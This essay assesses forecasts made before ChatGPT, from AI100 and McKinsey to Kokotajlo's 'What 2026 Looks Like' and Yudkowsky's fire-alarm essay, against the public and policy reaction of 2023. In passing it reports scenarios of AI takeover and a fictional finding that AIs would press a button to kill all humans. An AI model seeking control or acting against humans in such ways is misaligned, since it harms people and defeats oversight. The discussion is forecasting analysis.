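The US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, published *Global Trends 2040* in March 2021. The report predicted that AI would improve almost every part of life by 2040, but it covered consumers only in a list of examples that included health care, transport, personalised education, crop yields and software for everyday tasks. Its five scenarios centred on the fortunes of democracies, rivalry between the United States and China, the division of the world into trading blocs, and a food crisis caused by climate change. None centred on an AI product or on what voters thought of one. The report did name runaway AI as a possible threat to life on a global scale, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war, the same two comparisons that the extinction statement would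 draw in 2023. But it presented runaway AI as a danger for governments to consider and did not describe any public worry about it.

Amy Webb, an American futurist, put consumers at the centre of *The Big Nine* (2019), named after the nine American and Chinese companies, including Google and Baidu, that she thought would control AI. She wrote three scenarios for the following fifty years. In the middle, "pragmatic" scenario, families become tied to one company's assistants, appliances and records, and cannot easily leave. They sense that they are losing control of small decisions, but it happens gradually and they resign themselves to it. In the optimistic scenario, governments and companies join an international alliance to keep AI safe, which resembles the summits that began in 2023. Webb foresaw widespread AI in the home and, in a separate scenario, an official response to AI, but she did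 not expect popular alarm to lead from one to the other.

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, and the science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan came closest to foreseeing ChatGPT. Their *AI 2041* (2021) has ten stories set in 2041, each with an essay by Lee on the technology. In "The Golden Elephant", a family in Mumbai joins an insurance scheme whose apps reward good habits with lower premiums, and the software tries to steer the teenage daughter away from a boy it treats as a risk because of his caste. In "Twin Sparrows", two orphaned brothers in Korea grow up with AI companions that talk to them, teach them and adapt to their personalities. Lee's essay on that story discusses GPT-3, connecting conversational companions with the kind of model that ChatGPT would use a year later. But the book describes life twenty years ahead, and the objections in these two stories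 are private. The public consequences in the book come mainly from unemployment, as in "The Job Savior", where the United States has tried a universal basic income and abandoned it.

### The marks

| Text | Mass use | Attention | Risk concern | Official response | Total (of 8) | Reason for the zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI100, first panel (2016) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | none |
| McKinsey Global Institute (2018) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | foresees talk of overhype; advises governments without forecasting laws |
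| Webb (2019) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | public resigns itself; silent on the press |
| National Intelligence Council (2021) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | silent on public opinion of AI |
| Lee and Chen (2021) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | silent on press and markets |
| AI100, second panel (2021) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | advises governments without forecasting laws |

These forecasts all score 1 for mass use, but for different reasons. McKinsey's researchers get the point for foreseeing adoption by companies, and the others for foreseeing consumer products of the wrong kind or in the wrong decade. Lee and Chen have the best case for a 2, and miss it only because their date was wrong.

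The first AI100 panel's 4 is the highest mark so far for any text from before the release, above Christiano's 3. Its point for attention is the most generous in the table, because the panel described a public surprised by cars. The panel also called pressure for regulation all but inevitable, but pressure is not yet a law or a summit, and the panel didn't say when it would come or what governments would do. One could still argue for a 2 on official response. The second panel was mainly describing 2021, so it earned its points for attention and risk concern by observing a trend that continued.

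### Whether companies were the right place to look

McKinsey's researchers could reasonably reply that they set out to measure economic output. Someone who would pay $10 a month for a chatbot but gets it free is better off by $120 a year. Economists call this benefit consumer surplus, but the person's use of the chatbot adds nothing directly to GDP. The 2016 AI100 panel also noted in a footnote that GDP is a poor measure of many digital goods and can appear to fall while people's lives improve. By late 2026 OpenAI claimed over 100 million paying users and more than 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one payer for every twelve users. A model could leave out most of those people and still estimate output roughly correctly.

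Surveys from 2025 show that AI use was much more widespread among consumers than among firms. In work for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2025. About 49% used it outside work and 37% used it for work. In the same month, just under 10% of firms were using AI, according to the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses.

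That comparison exaggerates the gap. The bureau counted every firm equally, and most firms are tiny. At the time it also asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, which would leave out an accountant who drafts emails with ChatGPT. When it widened the question later that year to cover any business function, the share was nearly twice as high. In McKinsey's own 2025 survey, whose respondents come disproportionately from larger companies, 88% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Since the 2018 simulation weighted firms by economic activity, McKinsey's survey is probably the closer match, although it counts a company with a single use in one department. By that measure, adoption passed the simulation's 2030 figure of 70% about six years early.

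Absorption has been much slower. In the same 2025 survey, nearly two thirds of organisations had not begun to extend AI across the whole business, and fewer than four in ten reported any effect on operating profit. The "slow burn" in the 2018 model has been more accurate than the adoption figures. In that model the large gains arrive when companies absorb AI fully, which roughly fits wide adoption with little profit from it in the mid-2020s.

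The defence is weaker on how companies came to adopt AI. In McKinsey's yearly surveys, the share of organisations using it stayed around half from 2019 to 2023, then jumped to 72% in early 2024. In the 2018 model, competition between firms and their existing digital systems drive adoption, and employees' private use of AI plays no part. The timing of the jump suggests that managers and staff who had tried ChatGPT at home brought it, or a demand for something like it, to work. The timing cannot prove this, because the AI models that companies could buy also improved a great deal in 2023. But if consumer use did lead companies to adopt AI, leaving consumers out was a mistake even in a model of output.

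The 2030 figure for full absorption will be hard to judge for a related reason. In 2018 companies bought natural language, virtual assistants, computer vision and advanced machine learning separately, and a company that used all of them had gone through a long reorganisation. A company can now get all four in an afternoon by subscribing to a chatbot that reads images.

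## The case that the shock was foreseen

*What 2026 looks like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo posted on LessWrong in August 2021, is the strongest candidate for a text that foresaw ChatGPT's reception. It describes popular chatbots, wild hype in 2023 and hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026. Kokotajlo was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a very large scale. He set his conversational companions in 2022, while Lee and Chen's book, published a month after his post, set them in 2041. He doesn't describe a public that fears AI. That fear appears in some much older texts that were wrong about nearly everything else.

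### Writing forwards

Kokotajlo wrote the scenario for a workshop on vignettes, short fictional accounts of how AI might develop. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and repeated the process. He complained that most authors choose an ending and then arrange events to reach it. An author who works forward from the present has to consider at each step what people would do next, whereas one who has already settled on a takeover needs a public that fails to stop it.

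He admitted that he had made a lot up and sometimes kept an implausible detail because he couldn't think of a better one. He expected reality to diverge quickly from his account, but he asked anyone who later criticized him for this to write their own trajectory from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. The National Intelligence Council, the second AI100 panel, and Lee and Chen also published in 2021, but none of them gave a year-by-year account.

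### The public in the story

In Kokotajlo's scenario for 2022, GPT-3 is obsolete. The big laboratories have models trained on images and video as well as text, and they adjust them to answer questions or hold an engaging conversation. People find the chatbots fun but erratic, and intellectuals dismiss them as shallow. The chatbots have few important uses, but people pay for them anyway. "The hype is building," he writes. The day after posting the scenario, he added that chatbots were already a business, with about 10 million active users in China and a world market of around $2 billion a year. One article projected growth of about 30% a year, and he predicted faster growth.

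For 2023, Kokotajlo writes that "the hype is insane now". In his scenario, everyone is talking about whether the models have common sense, and critics write bitter essays arguing that they don't. Investors put large sums into start-ups, most of whose products don't work yet. People expect AI assistants and companions to arrive at any moment, and Kokotajlo compares the mood with earlier excitement about self-driving cars and drone delivery. This is a very good account of how the press and investors behaved in the real 2023.

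In his 2024, the hype fades because the products have not lived up to it. Companies have "mostly captured" the kind of person who finds chatbots fun, and growth has slowed. The stereotype of the user as a naive basement-dweller, whose only friend is a chatbot they think is conscious, also puts people off. In reality, ChatGPT's weekly accounts more than tripled between November 2023 and November 2024. The stereotype fits ChatGPT's early users, who were apparently mostly male, a little better than the larger and more gender-balanced audience of 2025.

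The public does little in Kokotajlo's 2025, though a million gamers join a website to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, against an AI that plays as well as human experts. In his 2026, AI assistants finally work, the hype returns and the stock market soars. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, mostly for small practical help, such as whether to wear shorts or whether a cover letter sounds professional. Chatterji and colleagues found people using ChatGPT in similar ways in 2025. Many people in the scenario also treat their chatbots as friends, and users ask chatbots about the chatbots' own feelings millions of times a day.

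### What worries people in the story

Kokotajlo's scenario includes alarm about AI takeover, but only among people already working on the problem. By 2023 almost half of the AI risk community thinks that a point of no return will probably come by 2030, partly because conversations with the new chatbots are so uncanny. The community responds by starting a large project on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and nobody writes an open letter. In reality, members of the same community took their worries to the public in 2023 with the pause letter and the extinction statement.

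In Kokotajlo's scenario, the public worries about persuasion instead. By 2024 political campaigns and governments use AI to work out which posts move people towards an opinion, while online platforms use it to censor users and nudge them towards approved views. A "growing, bipartisan movement" objects. Russia splits the movement by setting people who fear censorship against people who fear Russian interference, though Kokotajlo thinks American politics would probably have split it anyway. By 2026 several countries have rules against AI propaganda, but they are patchy and often unenforced. The internet has divided into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Many Western governments can barely act, because their politicians have formed their opinions amid the same propaganda and censorship.

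No event in the story redirects this worry towards AI itself. The AIs of 2024 make dumb mistakes, which engineers notice and correct, and Kokotajlo states that there are no obvious warning shots or fire alarms. The nearest thing to one comes in 2025, when researchers find that in certain situations some AIs will press a button to kill all humans, and the press covers it excitedly. But the finding doesn't shock people, because they soon learn that a clever questioner can get an AI to do or say nearly anything, including say that Islam is true.

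Kokotajlo didn't intend this calm to be reassuring. In a later comment under the scenario, he explained that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over, and he had stopped there because he found takeover difficult to write about. His median date for AGI at the time was around 2029. So in the full version of his story, about a year before AI takes control, hundreds of millions of people are chatting with AI systems, arguing about censorship and asking the systems what they want. This is an unusual version of Barnett's inattentive humanity, in which people are fascinated by AI but do nothing about the danger Kokotajlo thought most important.

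### Marking the scenario

Kokotajlo gets 2 for mass use. He foresaw the right product and ordinary people using it for everyday purposes, and ChatGPT passed the number he gave about two years before his date. A stricter marker could give 1, because his chatbots spread gradually and stall in 2024, whereas ChatGPT gained users rapidly in its first two months. He also gets 2 for attention, because he described 2023 accurately, even though the slump he predicted never came.

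His scenario scores 1 for risk concern because it includes propaganda as a harm from AI, but its public never worries about losing control of AI. It also scores 1 for official response, because its rules arrive in 2026, cover only propaganda and do little. Its total of 6 out of 8 is two more than the 2016 AI100 panel's.

This could be luck, since anyone who searches enough scenarios will find one that fits. Suppose 20 people had written scenarios, each with a 5% chance of scoring 6 by accident. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That is a reason for caution about Kokotajlo's skill, but less of a reason to doubt his method. He started from a technology that already existed, asked what companies would obviously do with it next, and concluded that they would turn text predictors into chatbots. Several of his correct details follow from that step, which another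 writer could have taken.

After ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo commented that a month earlier he had felt "mildly bad" about putting chatbots at the centre of his story, but that ChatGPT's reception suggested things were "basically on trend". He admitted in another comment that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than the ones the public could use. He had also underestimated how quickly people would take up the technology. Nobody can say how likely he thought his 2023 scenario was when he wrote it, but his confidence seems to have been falling just before the launch.

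### Spicer's grading

The most systematic check on the scenario is *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), in which Jonny Spicer listed everything in its account of 2022 to 2024 that he could reasonably treat as a prediction. He scored each item 0, 1 or 2 for correctness, the scale also used here, and 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 meant that people already generally knew it and 5 meant that no trend pointed to it. He multiplied the two scores to get what he called "smartness". He took the framework from an earlier study of futurists by the research firm Arb.

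Spicer spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search. He changed several correctness scores after showing a draft to Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*. Lifland's work with Kokotajlo means he was not a fully independent check, although Spicer noted that Lifland had not reviewed every item and did not endorse all the scores.

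Two column totals in Spicer's table are wrong. He printed 8 partly correct and 6 incorrect predictions, but his yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. His grand total of 35 is right, since 19, 9 and 7 make 35, though a reader who spotted the errors concluded that it should be 37. The table below gives the corrected totals and a mean for each year calculated from his counts.

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Incorrect | Total | Mean correctness (of 2) |
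|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

Spicer reported a mean of 1.43, but his counts give 1.34. Elsewhere he mentions 33 predictions instead of 35, so the table and the mean may come from different versions of his spreadsheet. Kokotajlo did well by either figure. Arb's study gave Isaac Asimov a mean of 0.82, but Asimov was predicting events 36 years away on average, and Spicer called the comparison somewhat unfair.

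The decline from year to year is expected, since each year of the scenario builds on the one before. Five of the seven clear errors are in the claims about 2024. Spicer thought two claims seemed furthest off: the one about fading hype and a captured user base, and the one that new factories would ease the chip shortage. He also had the impression from skimming the list that Kokotajlo's technical claims were more accurate than his claims about society.

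The grading has two limits as evidence of whether anyone foresaw the public's reaction. It covers only what Kokotajlo wrote, so omitting public alarm did not lower his score. It also left out his one explicit forecast of how quickly chatbots would spread, the added note saying that the market would grow faster than 30% a year. Spicer found that prediction only afterwards, when he experimented with having OpenAI's o3-mini model extract predictions from the same text.

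### Kokotajlo's own verdict

In an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo thought reality had been closer to his scenario than even he had expected, and that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He acknowledged overestimating how quickly companies would build chip factories. He had also imagined assistants that played video games with their users, without working out that processing the images would cost a lot and bring in little revenue.

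He thought he had "basically missed" on propaganda, though he remained unsure, because the people who run such campaigns don't publish their results. In 2021 many technology companies had seemed to lean left and moderate speech accordingly. He had assumed they would continue with better tools, and that the right would respond by building its own internet. Instead, companies found that such moderation had become unpopular, and some began supporting Donald Trump.

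This helps to explain why his citizens' movement has no close counterpart in the real 2023. He took the public argument of 2021, which was about misinformation and censorship on social media, and added AI to it. Collier remarked that many people who made bold predictions about AI that year did the same. In the published conversation, they don't discuss the other half of the error, which is that the public began to hear about AI takeover and the story leaves this out.

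Collier suggested that Kokotajlo tended to be too optimistic about how fast things happen in the physical world. Kokotajlo replied that, if anything, he had underestimated how far AI would spread through society. He had written that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he said "it's already billions". He is right that his forecast was too low, but "billions" is hard to support. OpenAI had announced over 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Meta claimed a billion monthly users for its assistant in May 2025, and Google claimed over 750 million for its Gemini app in early 2026.

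Adding ChatGPT's February figure to the other two gives about 2.65 billion, but many people use more than one of these products, and the sum mixes weekly and monthly counts. Meta's total also probably includes people who used its assistant only in passing, since it is built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. It is safe to say that these products had at least a billion regular users in 2026, since ChatGPT alone passed that number. They could have had two billion different users, but these figures don't establish it.

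### Expecting interest without writing a scenario

About seven months after ChatGPT's release, a LessWrong user asked why people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, had prepared so little for public attention. The discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, drew answers from people who said they had expected the attention.

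One of them wrote that in 2022 it was "becoming clear that there'd be a huge flood of interest". He appears to be Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the extinction statement. Another participant calls him "Dan H", and he describes *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper by Hendrycks, as one of his own projects.

Hendrycks said he had long thought that Google would come to see AI as a mortal threat to its search engine once language models passed a certain score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that he had helped create. He expected them to pass that score in 2023. Before ChatGPT existed, he had also attended a rich person's party where well-connected guests were becoming much more anxious about AI. He therefore cut back his technical work in 2022 and began writing for a wider audience. He helped run a competition for short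 arguments about AI risk, started a textbook, and held back the natural selection paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4.

Hendrycks was right about Google. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. But they were reacting to a popular product rather than an exam score. His reasons concern a large company and a room of wealthy people, not millions of ordinary users.

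Hendrycks wrote all this after the event, when it was easy to remember having been confident. Another participant in the discussion recalled entering the competition in mid-2022 and winning money, which confirms that Hendrycks was working on how to explain AI risk before ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence that he expected a flood of interest, since anyone who thought the risk was serious might have run such a competition. One of the organisers added that they had never planned to use the entries for direct outreach.

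Another answer came from a researcher, almost certainly Rohin Shah, who had believed for at least a couple of years that alignment would "go mainstream at some point" and that the quality of discussion would then fall. The researcher was replying to someone who had just cited Shah's career as an example, and he said he had chosen to work at an industry laboratory so that he could advise people making important decisions. Shah's profile on the site describes him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind and the creator of the Alignment Newsletter.

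The suddenness of the change surprised Shah. He had assumed that as more people became convinced, the community could gradually ask governments and companies for more. If he had expected a jump, he would have wanted people to have "huge asks" ready in advance. His account is easier to believe than most recollections because it includes a mistake that he had no reason to invent. His correct prediction was also safe, because a claim that something will become mainstream "at some point" has no deadline by which it could be proved wrong.

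A former member of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute recalled guessing, around 2019, that people who worked on AI ethics and people who worked on AI safety would fall out badly when worries about AI went mainstream. He said he had proposed arranging visits to each other's conferences to prevent this, but nobody had time. The two groups did fall out. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues, whose 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" had set out harms from language models, publicly criticised the pause letter for dwelling on imagined future dangers instead of present ones.

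These recollections show that individuals expected AI risk to reach the public, but not that the group as a whole expected it soon. Another participant said that there had been no discussion of public opinion shifting so abruptly, and the person who asked the question conceded that the need to prepare was obvious only in retrospect. None of the recollections can be credited as forecasts, because nobody published them before the release.

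### Older accounts of a public fight over AI

Decades before Kokotajlo's story, a few writers described the public and political conflict that it leaves out. Their forecasts can be checked against what happened after ChatGPT's release, although they all wrote before modern language models existed.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented his paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected machines to take over more and more skilled work first, until only a small elite still did productive work. For a while, critics who doubted that machines could think would keep getting good press. Radical ideas would then spread faster and faster and soon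 seem commonplace.

Vinge argued that even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", progress would continue, because each advance in automation gives such an advantage that a country which bans it lets somebody else get there first. He didn't forecast that anyone would pass such bans, or name a single event that would trigger a government response. When his thirty-year forecast ran out in 2023, superhuman intelligence had not arrived, but governments were meeting to discuss the dangers of AI, which he had thought would be futile.

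Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who had spent years trying to build artificial brains, made the public's reaction central to his forecast. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would divide over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than people. He called the supporters Cosmists and the opponents Terrans. The Terrans, fearing extermination, would attack before the machines became too powerful to stop. He placed the war late in the twenty-first century and estimated that it would kill billions of people, based on the death tolls of major wars since the early nineteenth century.

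In de Garis's account, the conflict starts with consumer products. People buy household robots that clean, teach and converse, and each year's model is noticeably smarter than the last. As the robots get closer to human intelligence, owners begin to ask where it will end, and the question becomes political. De Garis used to ask audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects, and said they usually split roughly evenly.

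Of the texts assessed so far, de Garis's comes closest to the sequence of 2023, in which ordinary people tried a product, saw it improve and heard a public argument about whether its successors might kill them. The laboratories' rapid releases had the effect he expected robots to have. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, and the pause letter followed eight days later. His two camps have a faint parallel in the online quarrels between people who wanted a pause and the self-described "effective accelerationists", who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible. He was wrong about the kind of machine and the scale of the conflict, and his dates stretched over most of a century.

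Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, expected a shock that would help the field. In essays and interviews from about 2010 onwards, he argued that the field was waiting for its "Sputnik" moment, referring to the Soviet satellite whose launch in October 1957 alarmed the United States into creating NASA within a year. Goertzel thought that a sufficiently impressive demonstration of early AGI would have a similar effect, convincing the world that full AGI was achievable and attracting money and talent on a new scale. He gave no firm date.

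China had already had a similar experience with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee described those matches as China's Sputnik moment and reported that more than 280 million Chinese people watched the 2016 match against Lee Sedol. In 2017, less than two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, the central government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Hardly any of those viewers could have used AlphaGo, so the demonstrations had drawn public attention and an official response without mass use.

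Goertzel's idea fits the sudden public reaction to ChatGPT better than Shah's gradual picture does. It fits the cause of that reaction less well, because demonstrations of GPT-3 had no comparable effect. The reaction came only once the public could try a descendant of GPT-3 for free.

| Text | What sets off the reaction | When | Mass use | Attention | Risk concern | Official response | Total (of 8) |
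|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993) | steady automation | 2005–2030 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| De Garis (2005) | household robots that get cleverer each year | over decades, with war late in the century | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Goertzel (from about 2010) | a demonstration of early AGI | no firm date | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Kokotajlo (2021) | chatbots and AI-made propaganda | 2022–2026 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

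De Garis would have scored higher if dates and scale didn't matter, because he expected mass use, attention, fear and political conflict, each leading to the next. Vinge gets his zeros because he treated frightened governments as a hypothetical case, and his point for mass use is for automation at work. Goertzel's point for official response is generous, because he had government funding in mind rather than laws or summits. He gets a zero for risk concern because he wanted the world to become excited about AGI and did not picture the builders of the most advanced systems signing a warning about extinction.

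## The case that the public noticed but no alarm rang

De Garis and Goertzel both expected a machine to startle people into a response. In October 2017 Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no such moment would come in time. Barnett quoted the essay as an example of the belief that society would ignore AI risk. But Yudkowsky made the narrower claim that people could see plenty of worrying signs and still never all agree that it was time to act. The events of 2023 don't refute that claim as easily.

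### What an alarm does

Yudkowsky pointed out that a fire alarm is poor evidence of a fire, though most people would say it exists to inform them of one. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there had actually been a fire. Smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence, but people hesitate when they see smoke and leave when they hear an alarm.

He argues that the bell creates common knowledge, which means that everybody knows something, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. People who notice smoke don't know what the others in the room make of it, but when the bell rings, they know that the others heard it too and that nobody will think them foolish for leaving.

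Yudkowsky based this on an experiment with students in Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked each student to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

In a third version, three real subjects sat together. If each had behaved as people did when alone, the chance that none of them would report the smoke would have been 0.25³, or about 1.6%, so more than 98% of the groups should have reported it. Only three of the eight groups did. One of the 24 people reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

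Yudkowsky thinks the students were worried but hid it, and that each looked around and saw others who were also trying to look calm. In *Beyond Fire Alarms*, a long reply to him, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts notes that Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, in which people see calm companions and conclude that the smoke is harmless (Grace, 2021). If Yudkowsky is right, people who worry about AI mainly need permission to say so, whereas if Latané and Darley are right, people have taken the general calm as a sign of safety and need to learn that others are worried. A public statement by respected scientists would help in either case.

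Grace also doubted that alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a fire alarm rang as the smoke came in, and the subject surrounded by actors still stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. If real alarms often fail to make people act, the lack of one for AI is less of a special disadvantage.

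The experiment may not apply to every emergency either. The podcast Skeptoid described a study of video recordings of real aggressive conflicts. At least one bystander intervened in about 90% of them, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. But a fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than smoke from a vent, and AI risk is more like the smoke.

### Why scientists would not see it coming

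Yudkowsky was arguing against people who thought AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful safety work yet. He thought they planned to wait for a sign and would not recognise one. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. People further from the leading project would have been even more surprised.

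He had tested AI experts' foresight himself at a conference. After a panel had agreed that AGI was very far away, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, results on the schemas improved unexpectedly but remained below 80%.

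From articles by leading researchers, Yudkowsky drew three conditions under which they would believe that AGI was near:

- They can personally see how to build it with their current tools.
- Their own work no longer makes everything seem difficult.
- An AI impresses them with its intelligence in ways that still feel magical, including in conversation.

He thought none of the three would come in time. Only people at the leading project could meet the first, and only around the time they succeeded. The second would never arrive, because laboratories pay people to do whatever is hard that year, and better tools move them on to harder problems. He equated the third with AGI already existing. He concluded flatly that "there isn't going to be a fire alarm."

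The third condition looks weakest after ChatGPT. One reader commented under the essay that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether it was an AGI or his perception was wrong. Many users had the same impression without agreeing that AGI had arrived, so an AI can be impressive to talk to well before the end. Yudkowsky was writing about scientists rather than the public, but some of them changed their minds too. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped to found modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers.

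### 2023 by Yudkowsky's definition

An alarm in Yudkowsky's sense makes it common knowledge that action is due and makes acting socially acceptable. ChatGPT and the extinction statement did much to make it acceptable at least to talk about AI risk, but did little to create common knowledge that action is due.

| What people could now say without embarrassment | What nobody had done by the end of 2023 |
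|---|---|
| AI might cause human extinction | agree on how likely that is, or how soon |
| laboratories should pause | stop training a frontier model because of the pause letter |
| senators should ask experts for their "p(doom)", the probability of a catastrophe | pass an American law on the most powerful models |
| governments should cooperate on catastrophic risks | sign a binding treaty or limit the size of training runs |

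Elon Musk signed the pause letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. The extinction statement was even easier to sign because it called for no specific action, which probably helps explain why the heads of competing labs could all sign it.

Yudkowsky suggested a test for whether uncertainty is what keeps a person from acting. The person imagines that everyone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year and agrees on the right policy response. If acting on that policy would then feel much easier, the person was worried about other people's opinions, not the date. In 2023 millions of people heard that the danger was serious, but they had not agreed on a policy response.

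Some of his other predictions did badly. He wrote that any general social panic would be set off by a Hollywood film, unrelated to real progress, and focused on fairly trivial dangers. A real advance in AI set off the concern of 2023, which soon extended to human extinction. He also expected the heads of major research groups to go on writing articles against such fears until the end. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, kept writing them, but the heads of three rival laboratories signed the extinction statement.

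The essay scores 1 out of 8 on the four measures used here. It earns the point for risk concern, because the first public worries about ChatGPT, such as cheating in schools, were the lesser dangers he had in mind. But authors score points for foreseeing a reaction, and his main claim was that a reaction would fall short of agreement to act, so the low score doesn't refute it.

### What Yudkowsky and MIRI said afterwards

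A week after the date on the pause letter, Yudkowsky argued in TIME magazine that the letter's proposed six-month pause was far too short (*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*). He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments tracking specialised chips and willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also wrote that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because he thought it was saner than what he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

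The reaction fits his reading of the smoke experiment. Someone with no colleagues in AI who hears the argument for the first time is a little like the student alone in the room. In one anecdotal example, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum sent the TIME essay to four friends who had nothing to do with AI. One wanted to slow development drastically, and another supported safeguards but found the article overwrought.

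Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further in January 2024, when its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published an account of its strategy. MIRI (2024) admitted that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than its staff expected, and called their responses "pretty reasonable". Bourgon had attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). He wrote that MIRI would not have predicted that much interest at the beginning of 2023.

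Both the public's reaction and the technology had surprised MIRI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and they now thought that developers might reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no new ideas. This made MIRI more pessimistic about AI, even though it had grown more hopeful about people. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI reported that its top priority was now public communication and policy change, after years of mostly technical research. It still thought policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of seemed worse.

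Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote to the strategy. She expected influencing decision-makers at the laboratories to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

MIRI's hopes did not lead it to lower its demands. In May 2024, its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (Duleba, 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*). At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) still considered an extinction-scale catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended the research. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the same case to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). So they had been wrong about whether people would listen, but they did not think being heard had changed the outcome.

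### Attention that cost little

A defender of the older stories can build on this by arguing that the stories needed only a response too weak to change what developers did. Hobbhahn, Christiano and Kokotajlo all described one. On this view, the writers were wrong about news coverage but right about the response's effect on developers, which decides whether anyone survives.

An adequate response requires society to notice the danger in time and then make sacrifices large enough to matter. Suppose a pessimist gives the first a 30% chance and the second, if the first happens, a 10% chance. He puts the chance of an adequate response at 3%. If 2023 persuades him that society is certain to notice, that chance rises only to 10%. Barnett's evidence was mostly about whether society would notice, but most of the disagreement is about whether it would then make those sacrifices.

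The executive order of October 2023, the first item on Barnett's list, shows why the pessimist might keep *c* low. It imposed reporting duties on companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations but did not limit training. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. Biden had issued the order without a vote in Congress, so President Trump could revoke it the same way on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

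Other official responses weakened too. The Bletchley meeting had been an AI Safety Summit, but the French government called its successor in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had given up its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic had made the pledge in September 2023, when concern was high, and it was one of the few that could have been expensive to keep.

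The revocation shows that public concern about AI had not made the order politically risky to cancel, which is a serious problem for Barnett's expectation that rules would tighten as the systems improved. Trump had promised during his campaign to cancel the order as part of a general reversal of Biden's policies, and few voters can have chosen a president because of reporting rules for AI, so the revocation does not show that the public had lost interest.

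### The replies: laws and pauses

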